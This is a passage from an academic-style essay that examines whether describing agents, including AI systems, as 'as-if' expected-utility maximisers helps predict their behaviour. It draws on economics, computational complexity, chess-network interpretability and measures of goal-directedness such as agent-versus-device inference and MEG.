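Friedman thought that false assumptions about managers could be as harmless as the false assumption that a ball falls through a vacuum. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki argues that this comparison is mistaken. Assuming a vacuum removes a minor influence so that the theory can concentrate on gravity, which really does pull the ball down. Assuming that firms pursue maximum profits supplies the main influence, so its counterpart is gravity. The counterpart of the vacuum would be the assumption that firms have no other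 motives.

Mäki therefore distinguishes two kinds of as-if claim. Some describe things as behaving as if only certain real forces were at work, and others as if certain unreal forces were. The falling ball is an example of the first kind, and the leaves are an example of the second. A claim of the first kind can be restated as one that should be literally true. For the ball, the restated claim is that air resistance is too weak to matter for the purpose at hand. The claim about the leaves can't be restated this way, because leaves don't deliberate at all. The prediction about them is correct because sunlight makes leaves grow, a cause the model omits.

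The formula for the shopping agents could be either kind. Claude Sonnet 4 may do something like scoring all eight products, with small errors. The formula would then work for the same reason as the vacuum assumption, and an observer would only have to check that the errors stay small. But if nothing in the model resembles a score, something else must explain why its purchases fit the formula. Until someone finds that explanation, it's hard to know how far to trust the forecasts.

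Lehtinen (2013), in *Three kinds of ‘as-if’ claims*, shows that a model can correctly identify what drives an agent's choices even if it badly misdescribes the agent's calculations. His example is a model of strategic voting, in which people vote for a candidate who isn't their favourite. Each simulated voter converts a noisy signal about other people's preferences, such as −0.298234, into a probability, such as 0.267543. The mathematics for this step takes four pages. The voter then combines these probabilities with utilities.

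No real voter does this, but Lehtinen thinks that real voters do consider how likely each candidate is to win and how much they care about the result. He cites an example from the political scientist Anthony Downs, in which a voter prefers the Right party to the Centre and the Centre to the Left, and believes that the Right is least likely to win. If she greatly prefers the Right and sees little difference between the other two, she will probably stay with the Right. If she only slightly prefers the Right to the Centre and abhors the Left, she is more likely to switch to the Centre.

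This is why the model can predict how votes will change after a new poll. Evidence that voters pay no attention to a candidate's chances would count against the model, but showing that they can't do four pages of mathematics would not.

Other uses of "as if" make no claim about the mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, treats a thermostat as if it had desires. When the economist Ken Binmore says that a person chooses as though maximising expected utility, he means only that her choices satisfy the consistency conditions of a representation theorem. Lehtinen adds that someone could try hard to maximise expected utility and still break these conditions through arithmetic errors.

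When someone says that an AI system acts as if it maximised expected utility, they might mean that it roughly does maximise it, that it responds to the same considerations as a maximiser, or only that its choices are consistent. The first two give an observer some reason to expect the pattern to continue in new cases. The third only summarises the pattern, so the observer needs some other reason to expect it to continue.

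### How expected utility did on its own test

If theories are judged by how accurately they predict, expected utility theory should be held to that standard. In 1948, Friedman and Savage had little evidence to test it against. They listed five broad facts about how people gamble and buy insurance, and chose a utility function that fitted those facts.

In a second paper, in 1952, Friedman and Savage looked for indirect evidence. They argued that the axioms are so appealing that readers would not deliberately violate them, which is some reason to think that people mostly don't violate them. Starmer objects that people might endorse a principle and still fail to follow it. One could answer him with a theory of how people's principles control their choices, but Friedman and Savage had said that they didn't need a theory of the mind. One could also check whether people actually follow the principles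 they endorse.

Savage himself is a well-known counterexample. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices, which Starmer gives in this form:

| | 10% chance | 1% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $2,500,000 | nothing | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | $2,500,000 | nothing | nothing |

Many people choose gamble 1 over gamble 2 and gamble 4 over gamble 3, which violates the independence axiom. The axiom requires ignoring the last column, because it is the same for gambles 1 and 2 and the same for gambles 3 and 4. Without that column, the two choices are identical, so anyone who prefers 1 to 2 should also prefer 3 to 4.

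When Savage first saw these gambles, he chose 1 and 4. After thinking it over, he decided that he still believed in the axiom and changed his second choice to gamble 3. The theory failed to predict his original choices, but it succeeded as a guide to choosing well because it helped him find what he considered a mistake.

Rejecting independence as a principle doesn't explain the results of a famous experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people chose how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group faced the same programmes, described by how many people would die instead of how many would be saved, and only 22% chose the certain option. The outcomes are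 the same in both versions, so a utility function that scores only outcomes can't explain the difference.

A defender can say that these are one-off questions in a laboratory, and that markets teach people to do better. Starmer thinks this is partly right. People typically demand much more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it, but the gap shrinks in repeated auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In such an auction, nobody can do better than to bid what the object is worth to them. People who bid too cautiously miss trades they would have liked, and may learn from this.

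Here Friedman's missing premise seems to hold, since a particular market punishes a particular mistake and the mistake becomes rarer. But Starmer wants evidence of such a process in each case, instead of a general faith in markets. He also points out that rarely seeing anyone run a money pump doesn't show that people's preferences are consistent. The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden showed that agents can break most of the usual conditions and still be immune to money pumps.

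This suggests asking which mistakes an AI system's training penalised, and how often. If training never penalised the system for changing its answer when a question was rephrased, there is little reason to expect a stable utility function to predict its answers.

### Doing what nothing could compute

Practice can teach a billiard player to make nearly the best shot, because people are physically able to make it. For some problems, though, perhaps nothing could find the best act in time, even with practice.

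Suppose an agent sees a red or green light and then presses one of two buttons, and does this ten times. There are 2 possible histories of lights after the first step, 4 after the second and 1,024 after the tenth, which makes 2,046 in total. A deterministic policy assigns a button to each of these histories, so there are 2^2046 such policies, a number with 616 digits.

The agent can use backward induction from the last button, like the professor in the money-pump examples, instead of comparing every possible plan one by one. The lights may depend on which buttons it has pressed, so it has to consider each possible history of lights and buttons. For 10 steps there are 2 + 8 + 32 + …, or 699,050, of these, which a laptop can handle easily. But each additional step makes the number about four times larger. A machine that handles a billion histories per second would take about 12 minutes for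 20 steps, 24 years for 30 steps and 25 million years for 40.

These figures don't rule out a shortcut. For example, if the current light contains all the information that matters for the future, the agent needs only one value per light and step, or 80 values for 40 steps. But computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no general shortcut exists for some problems, which they call NP-hard. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. For a problem of size 100, the square is 10,000, while an exponential such as 2^100 is more than a million trillion trillion.

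In cognitive science, many researchers work out what the best behaviour would be, given a person's goals and environment, and then test whether people behave that way. The best behaviour is often NP-hard to compute. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford have replied that this doesn't matter, because people don't do the calculation and only behave as if they did. Birds can fly without knowing any aerodynamics. van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, consider five things that this reply could mean, and they argue that none of them solves the problem:

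- The agent finds the answer without computing it. People have claimed that soap bubbles solve an NP-hard problem about connecting points with the shortest network, and that proteins solve another when they fold. These claims have not held up, and even quantum computers are not known to solve NP-hard problems efficiently.
- The agent computes the answer unconsciously, or in something like a neural network. This is still an algorithm, and NP-hardness rules out fast algorithms of every kind.
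- Evolution or learning did the work in advance. If this means that evolution shaped the ability, the agent still has to use the ability on each new problem, and that is the part that takes too long. If it means that evolution stored all the answers, it must have stored one for every sentence a person could hear, including those that nobody has ever said.
- The agent uses rules of thumb. Then it must give a different answer from the ideal in infinitely many cases, and the correct theory of its behaviour is the one that describes the rules of thumb.
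- The agent comes within some guaranteed distance of the ideal. This works for some problems. But for many models of reasoning under uncertainty, getting a guaranteed approximation is also NP-hard, so anyone who makes this claim has to show that it is true of the problem at hand.

The argument about rules of thumb seems less damaging if the goal is prediction. A forecaster may not care about infinitely many errors if they occur in cases that hardly ever come up. NP-hardness is about the worst cases, and a rule of thumb can give the ideal answer in almost all the cases an agent meets. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that an NP-hard ideal can be a useful working hypothesis, though they think researchers eventually have to replace it. But a forecaster can't tell from the ideal alone which cases are the exceptions, and has to know something about the rule of thumb to identify them.

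Their own solution is to restrict the range of problems, much as birds fly well in normal weather but not in every storm. A researcher who finds that computing the ideal is NP-hard can look for a quantity that stays small in everyday life and check whether the problem becomes manageable when it does. Suppose the computation takes 2^*k* × *n* steps, where *n* is the number of facts the agent has to consider and *k* is the number of uncertain facts that affect each other. With 1,000 facts, of which 10 are uncertain and affect each other, it takes about a million steps. If all 1,000 did, no computer could finish.

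An agent that solves this restricted problem behaves exactly like the ideal in everyday cases but must differ from it in infinitely many others. Van Rooij and colleagues consider this meaning of "as if" harmless because it comes with a statement of where it applies.

Bales replies to the worry about computation in a similar way. An AI could distinguish only a few coarse states of the world, or approximate the ideal, or act like a maximiser only in some domains. This makes the as-if claim much more believable. For example, an agent that considers 5 yes-or-no matters instead of 50 has only 32 combinations to deal with.

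But it also makes the claim harder to use, because an observer now has to know which 5 matters the agent considers to predict its choices. If a shopping agent treats all couriers as the same, it won't pay extra for a reliable one, even if it cares a lot about getting the parcel. The other two options likewise require the observer to know in which direction the approximations err and where the domain ends. The observer might learn all this from experiments on the agent's behaviour, but not from its utility function alone.

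### Charging the agent for thinking

Another response is to include in the model the time and computing power that thinking uses. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, propose asking which decision method is best for an agent with limited amounts of both. They score a method by the expected utility of the acts it leads to, minus a penalty for the time and computing power it uses.

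Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and the agent's experience supports a 70% chance that it's in the left one. The agent can estimate this probability only by imagining what might happen, and each time it does so, there is a 70% chance that it imagines the prize on the left. It then bets on the box where it imagined the prize more often. Each imagined case reduces the agent's payoff by 2% of the prize.

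| Cases imagined | Chance of betting on the left box | Chance of winning | After subtracting the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a coin flip) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 56% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% | 55% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% | 53% |

The best method is to imagine a single case and bet on it. Ordinary expected utility theory predicts that the agent will always choose the left-hand box, whereas this model predicts that it will choose the right-hand box 30% of the time. The model also predicts how this rate will change with the stakes. If the prize is four times as large and thinking costs the same, each imagined case costs only 0.5% of the prize, so it is best to imagine nine cases. The agent will then choose the right-hand box only about 10% of the time.

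Models like this predict some apparent mistakes, but finding the best way to think can be harder than the original decision. An agent can avoid that problem if evolution or training found the method beforehand. But we would then need a reason to believe that training found the best method and not just one that was good enough, and Friedman's argument lacks the same premise. A researcher also has to decide which methods the agent could use and how much effort each one takes. If they can choose the amount of effort after seeing the data, they can make almost any mistake look optimal.

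This is somewhat easier with AI systems than with people, because a forecaster can count the seconds a system takes, the processor operations it runs or the words it generates before it answers. But a forecaster who uses these numbers is no longer ignoring what happens inside the agent.

### Does a chess network look ahead?

Chess is a good test of how false an as-if account can be. No computer can work out perfect play from the opening position. A conventional engine such as Stockfish literally looks ahead. It searches through sequences of possible moves and replies, evaluates the positions it reaches, and works back to the move that leads to the best result.

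Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a neural network to play without any such search. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million games, which gave them about 15 billion examples. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the program runs the network on every legal move in the current position and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without explicitly calculating the opponent's replies.

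In fast games against humans on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was around 2300. One reason for the gap may be that humans often resign in hopeless positions, while programs make their opponent finish the game.

For each move, this program's network gives a probability to each of 128 ranges of winning chances, and the program computes the average and picks the move with the highest. That is an explicit expected-utility calculation, but it covers only the moves available now, and the program does not seem to look ahead. It therefore fully fits neither category of maximiser. Stockfish looked ahead when the training data was prepared, and that earlier work replaces computation at the time of the decision. Most positions in a new game never appeared in training, so the network can't have stored all the answers and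 has to generalise, which it does imperfectly.

A network like this might still learn to consider future moves within the computation that leads to a single answer. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in a network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine that normally combines its network with search. They switched off the search and used puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker network could not.

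For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position in which the winning move no longer worked. They ran the network on both positions and copied its internal activity for one square at a time from the altered position into the original. If the network's confidence in the winning move dropped, the activity for that square must have mattered. Some of the largest drops came from the square where the player's second move would land, even though the network only had to output the first. The researchers also found a part of the network that carries information from that square back to the square of the first move. A simple classifier could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy, in positions where the network rated a single line as best.

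In these positions, "it looks ahead" is closer to the truth than one might expect of a network that doesn't search, because the network represents a move it may make later, and this affects its current move. But the researchers chose positions where looking ahead was especially likely to be necessary, and they did not show that the network compares many lines of play as Stockfish does. They also studied Leela's network, which may work differently from the one that Ruoss and colleagues trained.

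Later studies give mixed evidence on whether Leela's chess network chooses moves by searching ahead. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but how much it does so varies a lot from position to position. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which moves the same network favours at intermediate stages of its computation. The network sometimes favours the winning move halfway through but ends up choosing another, which a search that had found a forced win would not normally do.

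For most purposes, a human opponent can ignore how these programs work and expect strong moves from either kind, but they behave differently in some situations. If Stockfish gets more time, it searches further and usually plays better, while a network that passes each position through a fixed number of layers gains nothing. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained also sees only the current position and not the earlier moves, so it can't tell when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which allows the opponent to claim a draw.

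The chess program sometimes has trouble finishing games it is clearly winning. Its training data gave every forced checkmate the same top score, whether it was two moves away or ten. When several moves win, the program may therefore pick one almost at random, turn after turn, without getting any closer to checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by having Stockfish check the program's choice whenever its top five moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99%. An observer who expected the program to act as if it were planning a checkmate would have been wrong in the positions where the win looked easiest.

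## When a utility model predicts nothing, and how to give it content

Anyone who expected the chess program to plan its checkmates could discover from its games that this was wrong. Some descriptions of an agent as a maximiser carry no such risk, because they fit whatever the agent does. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for producing them. Take any agent and list its policy, meaning the action it would take after every possible history of observations and actions. Then define

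U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

The agent collects 1 at every step, and no other behaviour collects more, so it maximises this function. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. It scores 10 over ten steps, and would score 9 if it held still once. His other examples include an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A" and one that follows a randomly generated table. All of them maximise expected utility, and there is no particular way to exploit any of them.

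Bales does something similar for an agent that looks like the victim of a money pump. It starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. But if it values having a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3 at ten pence each, and no other fruit at any time, it has paid three pence for fruit it values at thirty pence.

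A modeller can choose the agent's credences just as freely as its utilities. Suppose a walker wants only to stay dry but leaves his umbrella at home in every storm. He is still maximising expected utility if he is certain that umbrellas attract rain. So Bales thinks a forecaster has to restrict which credences the model gives the agent, as well as which utilities, for example by assuming that the agent's beliefs roughly fit the evidence.

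### What follows from this

The claim that an agent behaves as if it maximises expected utility, for some credences and some utility function, excludes no behaviour. Someone who knows only this about an advanced AI can't rule out that it will twitch for ever. Bales therefore rejects Informativeness, the premise that this claim helps people predict what an AI will do.

Some utility models do have content. Any twenty points on a graph, if no two are directly above each other, lie on some polynomial curve of degree 19 or less, so we learn nothing about the points from finding that they lie on one. But if they all lie on a straight line, that is surprising and suggests where to look for the twenty-first. Similarly, the shop formula specifies how much price, ratings and position affect Claude Sonnet 4's choices, and the next batch of purchases could prove it wrong. The utilities that researchers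 have fitted to language models also have content if they predict choices outside the data used to fit them.

The construction also does not make von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem trivial. Shah points out that he assumed a known policy in a world without chance. Most of the axioms concern lotteries, so in such a world they require only a transitive ranking, which we can always produce by ranking the history the agent chose above those it didn't. If the outcomes are sums of money and the agent faces gambles over them, the axioms rule out some behavior, such as the usual pattern of choices in Allais's gambles.

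Shah argues that limiting the argument to intelligent systems doesn't exclude the twitching robot, because the robot could contain an excellent model of the world that never affects its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but if we exclude it for that reason, the argument relies on facts about what people build as well as on coherence.

He thinks it would make a difference if the agent were an explicit maximiser, because a utility function that a system represents internally has to be relatively simple, and simple utility functions mostly lead to goal-directed behaviour. If he is right, learning that an agent is an explicit maximiser is more informative than learning that it is an as-if maximiser, because the first fact narrows down the possible utility functions. His argument seems most convincing for a function that a programmer wrote, since a network with billions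 of parameters has room to learn a very complicated one.

### Scoring states instead of histories

Shah's function is a history utility, since it scores sequences of observations and actions. The most obvious fix is to allow only state utilities, which score how the world is at a given time. Suppose the utility depends only on which fruit and how many pennies the trader has at the end. The trader ends with the apple it started with and three fewer pennies, so its trades were not optimal under any such utility that values pennies.

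Restricting utility to states of the world still allows some empty models. A function that gives every state the same score makes every act optimal. States can also include records of the past, so if the twitching robot keeps a log of its movements, a utility function can give a high score to states where the log lists exactly those twitches. A forecaster therefore has to say which features of the state count and rule out functions that treat differences in them as irrelevant.

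State utilities also exclude too much, because they leave out preferences about how a state came about. A museum wants the original painting rather than a perfect copy, even if nobody could tell the two apart from the state of the gallery. An AI that refuses to deceive anyone likewise cares how it gets a result. Shah says that state utilities can't capture everything people are interested in, and he sees no reason to assume that an AI would have a state utility.

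Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed an intermediate approach: slide a small window along the history, score what is visible at each position, and add up the scores. If the window shows only one moment, and the same fruit always gets the same score, no set of scores makes all three of the trader's swaps worth the pennies the trader pays for them. With a window of two moments, the scores can reward change itself, so the trader counts as a maximiser again. A forecaster who uses such a model therefore has to choose the window's width, and observing that the agent maximises something isn't enough to determine it.

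### Changing the circumstances

Another repair is to require that the utility function also predict what the agent does when circumstances change. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, stresses that Shah's robot just twitches, without wanting to twitch for as long as possible. An observer could test this by strapping down its arm. A robot that wanted to twitch would try to get free, whereas one that just twitches would keep pulling at the strap in the same rhythm.

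This requirement doesn't rule out Shah's construction. His list gives an action for every possible history, including those in which someone straps down the arm, and the utility function copies the whole list. The requirement helps only if the observer names the outcome before running the test. Strapping down the arm can disprove "it tries to keep its arm moving" but not "it does whatever its policy says."

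But nobody can test every circumstance, and many utility functions will fit the completed tests equally well. Most attempts to choose between them appeal to simplicity.

### Preferring simple goals

Demski grants that utility theory rules out no policy, but he points out that assuming an agent has simple beliefs and a simple utility function leads to different forecasts from assuming that its policy is simple. Suppose a mouse has turned left ten times and found cheese there each time. The simple policy "turn left" and the simple goal "get the cheese" both fit all ten runs. If someone then moves the cheese to the right, where the mouse can smell it, the policy predicts a left turn and the goal predicts a right turn. Demski expects simple goals to be the better guide to what people do in unusual situations, at least when they have time to think.

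Utility theory would be informative about AI if simple utility functions tended to explain the behaviour of highly capable agents. Demski states this as an empirical claim, but he admits that the usual coherence arguments don't establish it, and he isn't sure whether anyone can modify them to do so. His opponent in the discussion objects that utility theory makes rule-based ethics look very complicated, although many people live by such rules. Demski agrees that simple policies are often the better description of real agents.

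Fernandez uses simplicity to define goal-directedness. In his view, a system seems goal-directed to an observer if the observer can best predict it by modelling it as an expected-utility maximiser. That model may be best because it saves time. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle work through its code by hand, but it is much quicker to ask what a player who wanted to win would do. The model may also be best because it gives the shortest description, but this is not true for a robot that only twitches. A program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that simulates the world and searches for the act that best achieves whatever the twitching achieves, and it predicts the robot just as well.

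Shah replied that this definition can't support an argument about danger, because it also covers harmless things. Many of his relatives have no better way to model their laptops than as pursuing some goal, but nobody should conclude from this that laptops will take over the world. A mouse is also goal-directed, and it is harmless. Another commenter thought the definition would be of little use in practice. To find out whether a maximiser is the best model of a proposed AI, one has to work out how the AI would behave, and by then one could tell directly whether it would deceive people.

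The length of a description also depends on the programming language it is written in. Fernandez notes that switching languages changes the comparison by at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters for a very long record of behaviour, but for a short one the change could be larger than the difference in length between the two descriptions.

### Twenty choices and 64 goals

Suppose an agent chooses between left and right 20 times. Before watching, an observer lists 64 simple goals, such as reaching the red door, each of which determines what the agent should do in every situation. It takes 6 bits to say which goal the agent has, since 2^6 = 64. A lookup table that records all the choices takes 20 bits.

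If the agent chose by flipping coins, all 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences of choices would be equally likely. The 64 goals fit at most 64 of these sequences, so the chance that any of the goals fits would be at most 64/1,048,576, or about 0.00006. If one does fit, coin flipping is a poor explanation of the agent's choices.

The goal also predicts choice 21, but the lookup table doesn't, because it has no entry for that choice. Shah's copied-policy utility doesn't predict it either, because the observer would have to know what the agent will do at choice 21 before writing down what the utility rewards there.

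Agents make mistakes, so the observer might accept a goal that fits only 18 of the 20 choices. There are 190 ways to pick the two exceptions, so specifying them takes about 8 more bits. That brings the total to about 14 bits, which is still shorter than the table. With five exceptions, the total is about 20 bits, which is no shorter than the table.

The calculation depends on listing the goals in advance. Someone who looks at the choices before thinking of a goal to match them has implicitly chosen from a much longer list. If that list contained a million goals, finding one that fits would not be surprising.

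A utility model that fits every past choice can still predict the next one wrongly. If the red door was the nearest door in all 20 choices, then "reach the red door" and "reach the nearest door" both fit, but they may predict different choices next time.

Shah took up this difficulty in January 2023. He was looking for a meaning of "objective" with two properties. We should have good reason to expect that future AI systems will have objectives in that sense, and knowing a system's objective should let us predict what it does in novel situations. He went through several candidates and found that each has only one of the properties:

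| What "objective" could mean | Good reason to expect it? | Predicts novel behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward that developers used in training | Yes | No |
| A measure inside the network that it literally uses to score outcomes and choose | No | Yes |
| Something inside that loosely resembles optimising for a goal | Yes | No |
| Any utility function that fits all its behaviour, including copied policies | Yes | No |
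| A simple utility function that fits all its behaviour | No | Yes |
| A utility function that fits its behaviour in training | Yes | No |

Shah doesn't think it helps to pick the simplest utility function that fits the training behaviour, because several fairly simple ones may fit it but imply different behaviour in new situations. He would rather say directly what the AI tended to do in training, what it will probably do instead in a particular new situation, and why. He still finds the standard arguments about AI risk plausible enough to justify working on the problem, but he doesn't think they justify confidence that things will go badly.

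A commenter objected that the same reasoning would stop us from talking about people's goals, which is often a good way to predict what they do. Shah answered that with people we can rely on introspection and a lot of experience. He expected us to gain a lot of experience with AI systems too. Until then, his predictions would be similar to those of someone who talks about an AI's goals, but he would be much less certain of them.

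### Is a goal more than a good prediction?

Suppose we keep predicting an agent correctly by assuming that it wants to reach the red door. We can still ask whether it really wants to. Daniel Dennett answers that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when this helps us predict it. He calls this way of predicting the intentional stance, and contrasts it with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics and what the system is made of. On his view, if we can use the intentional stance to predict an agent's behaviour reliably and in a wide range of situations, the agent has beliefs and desires, and we don't have to find anything further inside it.

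Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Daniel Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices*. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third is a computer that plays a game. AlphaGo's policy network, for instance, plays Go well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

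The intentional stance can work for a system that only reacts to the current position. If predictive success is enough for a system to have desires, an as-if maximiser with a simple utility function can have them without ever computing an expected utility.

Mentalists think there is more to having preferences and beliefs than behaving as a theory that assumes them predicts. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences and beliefs to electrons and electromagnetic fields. We can't observe them directly, but they are real, and a theory that mentions them does more than redescribe what we observe. For a mentalist, successful predictions are evidence that the agent wants to reach the red door, but they aren't what makes it true that the agent wants to.

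This doesn't commit mentalists to studying the mechanism in detail. Dietrich and List reject the view that economists should explain behaviour in terms of brain processes. In *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (2020), Clarke doubts that there is a sharp line between the two camps. Many mentalists are functionalists, who think something is a desire because of the role it plays in producing behaviour. Clarke argues that functionalist hypotheses turn out to be only hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs.

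If Clarke is right, functionalists and behaviourists can disagree about what a preference is and still make the same forecasts. The dispute matters more for what counts as evidence of a preference. Someone who thinks of preferences as inner states, as Katja Grace does when she interprets coherence arguments, has a reason to look for them inside an AI as well as in its choices.

### Agent or device

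Orseau and colleagues developed a way to calculate which of the two stances to take toward a system. From a record of what the system observed and did, they compute the probability that it is an agent rather than a device. They describe an agent by what it optimises and a device by how it reacts to its inputs.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it. With 4 possible last moves and 6 things that can be in front, there are 24 situations. A device has a fixed move for each situation, chosen from 4, so there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible devices. An agent's goal is to reach a particular balloon, so there are only four possible goals. For each goal, the researchers worked out the best moves from every square.

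Both kinds of system can slip. An agent, for example, makes a wrong move with some fixed probability, and the researchers average over all values of that probability because they don't know it. They also average over the devices and over the goals. This gives the probability of the record if the system is an agent and its probability if it is a device. They start by treating the two as equally likely, so by Bayes's rule

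P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [P(record | agent) + P(record | device)]

The researchers' figures imply roughly these odds:

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
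| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because it is longer and the balloon was hard to reach by accident. The random case shows that the result only compares the two descriptions. The device description fits the random record better than the other description does, but rolling a four-sided die for each move gives that record a higher probability than either.

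The verdict also depends on which agents the researchers include. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It looked overwhelmingly like a device if agents had to keep one goal throughout, but overwhelmingly like an agent if they could occasionally switch goals. A triangle whose goal was to stay as far as possible from the red balloon would probably look like a device too, since none of the four goals describes it.

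One remedy is to include every device that a computer program can describe, and give shorter programs more weight. But one of these programs contains a planner and a goal, so it behaves exactly like an agent. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the planner to its description as an agent, however much evidence comes in. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which greatly weakens this limit.

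The method needs no access to the mechanism. But the researchers have to decide where the system ends and its environment begins, which goals the system might have, and what the system knows about the maze. They also assume that an agent is just as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a trivial one.

### How much better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it optimises something than by guessing at random. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. They proceed as follows:

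1. They draw a causal model with three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese.
2. They choose the decision they want to explain, which is the direction, and a target, which is getting the cheese. They assign utility 1 to getting it and −1 to missing it.
3. For every success rate that the mouse could have, they find the most random behaviour with that rate, so that they assume nothing else about the mouse. For a single decision, this behaviour picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). If β is 0, the mouse is flipping a coin, and the larger β is, the more reliably it goes for the cheese.
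4. They find the β that best predicts what the mouse actually does. Here it is about 0.69, which gives the cheese end a probability of 80%.
5. They take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's choices and subtract the same figure for a coin flip.

The result is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. Every run by this mouse doubles the odds that it is after the cheese rather than moving at random, so 20 runs raise them by a factor of about a million. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, 20 typical runs raise the odds by a factor of only about 47.

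A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

MEG avoids Shah's problem only if the target leaves out the system's own actions. If the target includes them and the utility functions are unrestricted, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. The researchers therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. They would have to choose a target that the text affects, such as whether a customer buys a product. If they don't know which utility function to test, they can try every one over that target and report the highest score.

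MacDermott and colleagues computed scores in a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal in the corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the best policy scored lower for the true goal, because a larger target is easier to hit by accident.

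But when the researchers searched for the utility function with the highest score, the score stayed high. The best policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks strongly directed at those squares. An observer who trusted this result would attribute too narrow a goal to the agent. If someone blocked the nearest squares, an agent that wanted to reach any goal square would try another, which an agent with the narrower goal would have no reason to do.

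One of their theorems concerns a similar ambiguity between ends and means. If an agent can affect next week's state only by affecting tomorrow's, its score for tomorrow's state must be at least as high as its score for next week's. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal before the long-term outcome occurs. But the observer can't tell from a high score for tomorrow whether the agent cares about tomorrow's state or only about what comes after it.

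Computing MEG doesn't require access to the mechanism either, but a record of past behaviour isn't enough. Researchers must be able to run different policies in the environment and measure the target. In complicated environments, the calculation may be intractable. The score applies only to the conditions in which they measured it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues think that understanding a network's internal algorithm might show which variables the network aims at, and do so more reliably when conditions change, but they considered behavioural methods more practical at the time.

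Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure how goal-directed a policy is without identifying its goal. They compare two ways of producing a policy, which are picking a random goal and finding a nearly optimal policy for it, or picking a policy at random. The score is how many times more likely the first method is to produce the policy than the second. If both methods are equally likely beforehand, and a classifier gives an 80% probability that the policy came from the first, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In a stricter version, the random goals reward only a few states, so an agent usually has to plan several steps ahead to do well.

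Researchers trained classifiers on policies for 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that the classifiers rated as more goal-directed stayed in the same state less often and tended to reach states with more ways to continue.

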